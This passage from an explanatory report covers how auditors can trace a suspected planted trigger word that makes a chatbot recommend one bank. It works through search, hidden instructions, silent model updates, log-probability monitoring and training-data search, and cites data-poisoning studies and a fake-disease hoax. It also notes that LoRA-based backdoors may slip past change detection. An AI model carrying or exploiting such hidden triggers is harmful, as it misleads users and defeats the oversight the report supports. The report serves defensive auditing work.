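Even if the filter works for one word, the planter may have reserved others. The auditor should test words with a similar form or meaning, and the developer can search the training data for documents that contain the trigger. The developer can also use its logs to estimate how many people received the planted advice and, if the harm is serious, notify them.

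### Who has to do this, and who can?

The developer is in the best position to keep testing, because it has the weights, the earlier snapshots and the traffic. An outside auditor with only paid access can run the word tests cheaply, using other companies' models as imperfect clean models. If the weights are open, the auditor can also examine the model's internal activity, but still has no central record of what people ask.

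A company that builds a savings adviser on someone else's model can see and filter its own users' questions, but it doesn't control changes to the model. Facchini argues that the company is still responsible for the system, and proposes that every response carry a record of the model version that produced it.

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to embed independent evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. Their tasks would include verifying safety practices and reporting incidents. They could also test models' responses to new words, although the plan doesn't mention this.

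The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor how those systems perform after sale (Article 72) and to report serious incidents (Article 73). High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring, so these duties would cover a system that decides who gets a loan, but usually not a general chatbot that answers questions about savings.

The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The starting date for monitoring is less clear. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement* describes a grace period, but another Digital Policy Alert entry gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which Articles 72 and 73 apply to high-risk systems covered by certain EU product-safety laws.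 The general postponement may therefore not cover the monitoring duties of providers of those systems.

The amended Article 72 also requires the European Commission to publish guidance on monitoring plans, according to a timeline by FPF (2026), a privacy think tank. Article 72 doesn't mention new words, but a provider could reasonably cover them in a plan to track performance over a system's lifetime.

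Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have separate duties under the Act, including testing their models and reporting serious incidents. A slight preference for one bank probably wouldn't qualify as a serious incident. For an ordinary chatbot, then, regular tests of new words are largely up to the developer, unless a customer requires them by contract.

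## Where did an odd response to a new word come from?

Suppose the monthly test has flagged "velmorate" and a larger second round has confirmed it. The chatbot that savers use recommends the favoured bank in 120 of 200 answers about the word, but almost never in answers about control words. A response planted before release would explain this, but so would web pages that the chatbot found, hidden instructions from the company that runs it, an update since the audit, or a guess that any model might make from the word's spelling. The auditor needs to know the cause before accusing anyone.

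Auditors can look for the source by removing possible causes one at a time, without putting any back, and checking after each removal whether the preference for the bank has disappeared.

| Cause | What should happen to the preference |
|---|---|
| Web pages | It disappears when the auditor switches off search |
| Hidden instructions | It disappears when the auditor calls the model without them |
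| Update since the audit | It disappears when the auditor goes back to the audited snapshot |
| Ordinary guess | It remains in the snapshot, and comparable clean models share it |
| Response planted before release | It remains in the snapshot, and clean models lack it |

Every step uses the same 200 questions. At rates of around 40 percent, a difference of less than about 10 percentage points between two sets of 200 answers could be due to chance. Several causes can act together, so the auditor should continue with the remaining steps if the rate drops only partway.

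### Switching off search

The auditor starts with a fresh account, because some chatbots carry over details from earlier conversations, and then turns off web search. If the bank now appears in 80 of 200 answers instead of 120, web pages caused part of the preference and something else caused the rest.

If the rate had fallen to almost nothing, the pages would be the most likely cause, but the weights could still contribute by making the model trust the bank's pages more than others. To check this, the auditor can save the pages the chatbot found, alter them in two ways, and paste each version into a separate prompt. In the first version, the auditor replaces the favoured bank's name with another bank's throughout the pages. If the answers switch to the other bank, the model is following the pages. In the second, the auditor replaces "velmorate" with a control word in both the pages and the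 question. If the preference vanishes even though the pages still praise the bank, the word itself matters, which points to the weights.

An experiment with an invented disease shows how hard it is to trace afterwards how a new word reached a chatbot's answers. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, wanted to show students how text from the web ends up in those answers. She and her team made up "bixonimania", a condition in which blue light from screens supposedly causes sore eyes and discoloured eyelids. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, they published two blog posts and two preprints (papers posted without peer review). The first blog post appeared on 16 March 2024, and the preprints followed on 26 April and 6 May.

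The team left plenty of clues for human readers. The lead author's name translates roughly as "lying loser", his university and its city don't exist, and the acknowledgements thank colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. One paper states that all of it is made up. The condition's name is also a clue, because "mania" is a psychiatric term that no doctor would use for an eye disorder.

In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania, an eye condition that researchers had invented, "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". On the same day, Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, according to NDTV's *Researchers Invented A Fake Eye Condition*. Perplexity, a search chatbot, put its frequency at one person in 90,000, and OpenAI's ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched. Some answers were to direct questions about bixonimania, and others were to questions about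 eyelid discolouration from blue light. Researchers in India later cited the fake work in a peer-reviewed journal, *Cureus*, which retracted their article in March 2026.

In an interview for Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström mentions two ways the name of the disease she made up could have reached the chatbots, through training or through search. She chose her sources with Common Crawl in mind, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training, but she also notes that chatbots take in live information from the internet. She doesn't describe a test that would distinguish between the two.

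Search is a much more likely source than training for the first answers, because less than seven weeks passed between the first blog post and the end of April, and a model usually reaches the public months after its training cutoff. The second preprint did not yet exist. Guessing may also have contributed, since a question that mentions blue light already gives the supposed cause. Later answers could realistically have come from training. ChatGPT could still bring up the condition in 2025, when the posts had been online for a year. In the interview, Osmanovic Thunström says that a chatbot suggested bixonimania only after it had gone through conjunctivitis, allergies and other explanations.

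Once the experiment became public, chatbots began to correct their answers, and Google said the earlier results came from an older model. This doesn't show where the earlier answers came from either, because news reports about the hoax would change search results, and a developer could also have changed its model. Two tests in 2024 could have settled this: repeating the questions with search off, and putting them to a model with a training cutoff before 16 March.

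### Manipulation or a lack of better pages?

If the response came from a web search, the auditor still has to ask why the chatbot relied on the pages it found. Researchers have disagreed about this in the case of the Pravda network, a group of Kremlin-linked websites. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33 percent of answers to relevant questions. NewsGuard suggested that the network was flooding the web to influence chatbots, a tactic known as LLM grooming.

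Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, tested this against another explanation, that chatbots cite such sites when they find few better sources. On 22 April 2025, the team put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. They ran four separate sessions of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern, and collected 416 answers.

Only 21 answers, or 5 percent, supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers, or 8 percent, cited the Pravda network, and just four of those used the link to support a false claim. Fourteen of the 34 were responses to NewsGuard's very specific questions, and the other 20 were responses to questions the team had written to match details found only in Pravda stories, such as claims about biological laboratories in Armenia. The team concludes that gaps in reliable coverage explain the citations better than grooming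 does, because successful grooming should have affected a broader range of questions.

The low rates are reassuring, but both explanations could be true. Someone has to write the pages that fill a gap, and *LLMs grooming or data voids?* acknowledges that people may create such gaps on purpose. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states may target these gaps. The argument about breadth is weaker for a backdoor, which is designed to appear only on its trigger. The team used the chatbots' ordinary websites and didn't compare answers with search on and off, so its results can't show whether training contributed.

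Both explanations could be true for "velmorate", and the auditor can count the pages about it by publisher. If independent sites explain the term a month later and the bank's share of the answers then falls, the lack of other pages was a large part of the problem.

### Removing the operator's instructions

A company that runs a chatbot usually starts every conversation with a system prompt, a set of instructions that users don't see. Changing these instructions can alter the chatbot's answers without changing the model's weights. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer et al., 2025) reports that this happened three times in 2025 to the version of xAI's Grok that runs on the social network X. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a faulty update for the third.

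A hidden instruction to recommend a partner bank would normally affect questions with "move" as much as questions with "velmorate", so the control words are already evidence against this explanation. But an instruction could name the word, for example as part of an advertising deal. The auditor can check by calling the model through its API, where the auditor writes the instructions. If the bank then appears in 78 of 200 answers, practically the same as the 80 with search off, hidden instructions were not the cause.

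A large drop would be harder to interpret, because the chatbot and the API may not run the same model. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined seven companies that offer both and found that none disclosed which dated snapshot its chatbot used. The operator could resolve this in minutes by running the chatbot's own model without the instructions.

### Going back to the audited snapshot

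Next, the auditor puts the questions to the snapshot from the original audit. If the weights are open, this requires only a stored copy and a hash to confirm that it is the right one. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the code. Suppose the snapshot recommends the bank in 82 of 200 answers. Then the response was in the weights at release, and no later update can explain it.

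If the stored snapshot had shown no preference, an update would be the likely cause. The developer would then have to examine the new version's training data, which might simply include the bank's public advertising.

An outside auditor of a closed model usually has no stored copy and has to trust that the model's name still refers to the same model. Abraham and Bucknall used public documents and ordinary API access to score nine developers on what they disclose about changes after release. The average score was 16.4 out of 37, with OpenAI highest at 23 and Meta lowest at 8. All nine offer dated or otherwise versioned names, and seven publish numerical results from safety tests. But only Anthropic names the exact snapshot it tested, and only for some of its results. None of the nine gives outsiders a way to verify that the model they reach is the one in the safety report.

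Some names openly refer to different models over time. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months. One person did the scoring, though a co-author then checked the evidence behind each score. The total also combines very different kinds of disclosure, so the complete lack of verification is more informative than the ranking.

It is technically possible for a host to keep exact versions of a model available. Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, does this and identifies each version by a hash of its contents. An auditor who noted the hash during the audit could return to the identical version after "velmorate" appeared. Other hosts sometimes keep a model after its developer has withdrawn it. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API in April 2026, but Amazon's cloud service listed it until September. Such a copy is useful but may have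 different settings. For example, Microsoft's cloud service runs OpenAI's models with a content filter that OpenAI's own API doesn't have.

Terms of use are another obstacle. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers either explicitly restrict benchmarking or prohibit competing uses in language broad enough to discourage benchmarking.

### How long does an audit result last?

Facchini measured how much a model's answers can change while its name stays the same. In the test, models decided whether to invest in a start-up, and how much, based on a pitch that stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied. Facchini ran it on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in September 2025 and again in September 2026, using the same dated model name and identical prompts, and collected 5,400 answers each time.

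The extra money that the model gave to founders from elite universities fell by about a fifth, and a preference for founders with French names disappeared. A joint test of nine such effects showed that the overall pattern had changed (p = 0.005). But when Facchini treated each founder name as one unit and corrected for the number of tests, none of the nine changes was significant by itself. The experiment also can't show whether OpenAI changed the weights, a safety filter or the hardware.

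The other three models from 2025 were no longer available for a repeat test. Their developers had retired two of them, and a hosting company had withdrawn the third from the service that Facchini used. OpenAI is due to retire GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. It gave three months' notice, although its stated policy for such models is six months.

Facchini argues that an audit result describes what one model name returned on one date. The result stops being valid when the provider changes or withdraws the model, and an auditor can't tell from the result that this has happened. The argument is strong even if GPT-4.1 changed only modestly, because outsiders can't test a retired model at all. It applies to suspicious results as well as reassuring ones. If a developer replaces the model a week after someone reports the "velmorate" answers, outsiders may be unable to confirm them, though the developer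 still could if it has kept the weights. Anthropic promises in its documentation to preserve its models' weights for as long as the company exists.

### Detecting a change from a single token

An outside auditor can't inspect a closed model's internals, but can monitor it for signs of change. Before a model writes a token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest ones. Chauvin and colleagues compare these log-probabilities over time to check whether a service has changed. In each period, they send the letter "x" ten times and request one token in reply each time.

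The numbers vary slightly even when nobody has changed the model, partly because the hardware processes many users' requests together. The team therefore averages them and calculates how far the averages have moved:

S = (1/n) × Σ |average log-probability of token i before − average after|

Here n is the number of different tokens in the replies. To judge whether S is larger than chance would produce, the team pools the replies, repeatedly splits them at random into two new groups, and recalculates S for each split. If 1 percent of the random splits give an S at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 0.01.

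The letter "x" works even though it has nothing to do with banks or new words, because most changes to a model affect all of its weights and so shift its output a little everywhere. To test the method, the team made 290 altered versions of five open models with up to 8 billion weights. The method could detect changes as small as one step of ordinary fine-tuning on a single example.

| Method | AUC for detecting a change | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
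|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparison of longer answers | 0.670 | $146 |

All the methods worked poorly on LoRA, a popular form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small set of additional weights. In one small model, a single LoRA step changed the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step. A backdoor added with LoRA might therefore go undetected, though planting one would take many steps.

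The team also sent hourly requests to 189 services from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, whose users might assume that the published weights never change. The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply and two said they couldn't share details, so the real number of changes is unknown.

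This amounts to 0.86 suspected changes per service per year. If changes occurred independently at that rate, a service would have about a 44 percent chance of changing at least once in the eight months before "velmorate" appears. The rate ranged from 2.2 a year at the hosting company Fireworks to zero across 19 OpenAI services. The OpenAI figure doesn't contradict Facchini's result for GPT-4.1, because most of the year between those two tests came after the monitoring.

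Log-probability tracking can't distinguish new weights from a new system prompt or new hardware, so it is most useful to the auditor when it finds no change. If tracking runs from the audit to the first odd answer and detects no change, today's model is probably the audited one, and the auditor can treat its answers almost like answers from the stored snapshot. But tracking has to begin at the time of the audit, and only 23 percent of the services that the team could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to hundreds of models, returned log-probabilities.

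For the others, *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that needs only text. The test repeatedly prompts a model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models differ in how often they pick each option, so the distribution of answers works as a fingerprint. In tests on 16 models, 250 requests spread over five questions were usually enough to detect that one model had replaced another, at a cost of less than 5 cents. An auditor could record the fingerprint at the audit and compare it later. But the team designed the test to detect a substituted model, and a small change that adds one backdoor might not alter the fingerprint. A change of settings can also cause a false alarm.

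### Do other models give the same answer?

The "velmorate" response is now known to be in the audited weights, but it could still be an ordinary guess. To check, the auditor asks several other models the same 200 questions, with search turned off. If they recommend the bank about as often as the audited model does, the likely explanation is the bank's prominence or the word's spelling. If they almost never recommend it, an ordinary guess is unlikely.

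Models from different developers can share a preference that nobody planted. In Facchini's experiment, an unplanted preference for elite universities appeared in all 16 test runs, which covered models from five developers. A preference found in only one model is therefore more suspicious than one that they all share.

But a response shared by several models could still have been planted, because several developers may have collected documents that the planter put on the public web. The auditor should include a model with a training cutoff too early to include those documents. If that model also recommends the bank, the documents can't be the reason. If only models with recent cutoffs recommend it, they probably learned to do so from something on the web, and the earliest affected cutoff gives a rough date for when the documents appeared. If only one model recommends it, the auditor should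 look more closely at that model's post-training data and at the people who had access to it.

The comparison models also have to be independent of each other, because two models built on the same open weights can inherit the same planted response. But if the audited model is an altered copy of an open model, the original is the best comparison. A response that appears only in the copy must have come from the later training or editing.

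If three independent models recommend the bank in at most one of 200 answers, the remaining explanation is that something specific to the audited model's training linked the word to the bank.

### Was the word in the training data?

A reserved word gives the investigator an unusual advantage, because any use of it in the snapshot's training data dates from before the word was publicly coined. A few uses might be accidental, but 300 documents that use the word as a verb and recommend the same bank would be very strong evidence that someone had prepared the word.

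Infini-gram, a search engine released in 2024, can find the relevant passages among trillions of tokens in open collections of training text. It sorts every position in the collection by the text that follows, so it can find a string by repeatedly halving the range in which the string could be. Searching 5 trillion positions takes only about 43 halvings. Because the index stores tokens, the investigator has to search separately for "Velmorate", "velmorating" and other forms that the tokenizer splits differently.

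The Allen Institute for AI, a research nonprofit, added a related tool called OLMoTrace in 2025. It takes an answer from one of the institute's open OLMo models and finds passages that appear word for word in the training data. This could help if the model repeats a sentence from the planter's documents, even when the investigator doesn't know which word to search for.

Researchers could test such searches on *Gaperon* (2025), a set of open English and French models deliberately released with harmless poisoning. The training data includes 130 entries about made-up facts and things. Researchers could ask the models about these facts and things and check whether a search finds the right entries. Because the entries are fabricated, few other texts should explain a correct answer.

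Outsiders can't search the training data of most large commercial models. Common Crawl is a partial substitute because many developers train on filtered versions of it. For GPT-3, it supplied more than 80 percent of the tokens. The archive also records when it captured each page, which is more reliable than a date the page's author can change. If the planter's documents appear in captures from before the model's cutoff, they were available for training.

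Finding matching pages in Common Crawl still doesn't show that the developer used them. Filters remove many pages and can favour others. *Gaperon* reports that common quality filters probably increase the share of leaked benchmark questions in training data, so the number of copies in the archive is a poor guide to how often a model saw a text. Finding nothing is also weak evidence of innocence, because Common Crawl does not contain the entire web (Mozilla Foundation, 2024) and a contractor's training examples would never have been on the web.

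If the developer has kept its training data, it can search for the word. It could also let an outside auditor submit a word and receive only the number of matching documents and the websites they came from, which would protect the rest of the data. Such searches would cost little compared with training and would help settle disputes about reserved words in particular.

If the word isn't in the training data, the investigator could look for documents that recommend the bank. If these documents use many existing terms for switching accounts, that would suggest a category trigger, and if they contain many different nonsense words, that would suggest an unfamiliarity trigger. The search can also fail completely, because an insider may have edited the weights directly. Training can also plant a response without the trigger appearing in the data, as Bouaziz and colleagues showed with long random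 prompts.

Finding the documents doesn't prove that they caused the response. A developer could test this by training two small models on the same ordinary text, including plenty of text about savings, and adding the suspicious documents to only one of them. If only that model favours the bank when a prompt contains "velmorate", the documents are the likely cause. If neither does, the result is less informative, because a larger model might learn a response that a small one can't.

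The documents may also help identify who planted the response, through their publication dates, the owners of the websites that hosted them, or wording they share with the later advertising campaign. The bank named in the answers is an obvious suspect because it profits, but a marketing agency may have acted without its knowledge, or a competitor could have planted the response to discredit it.
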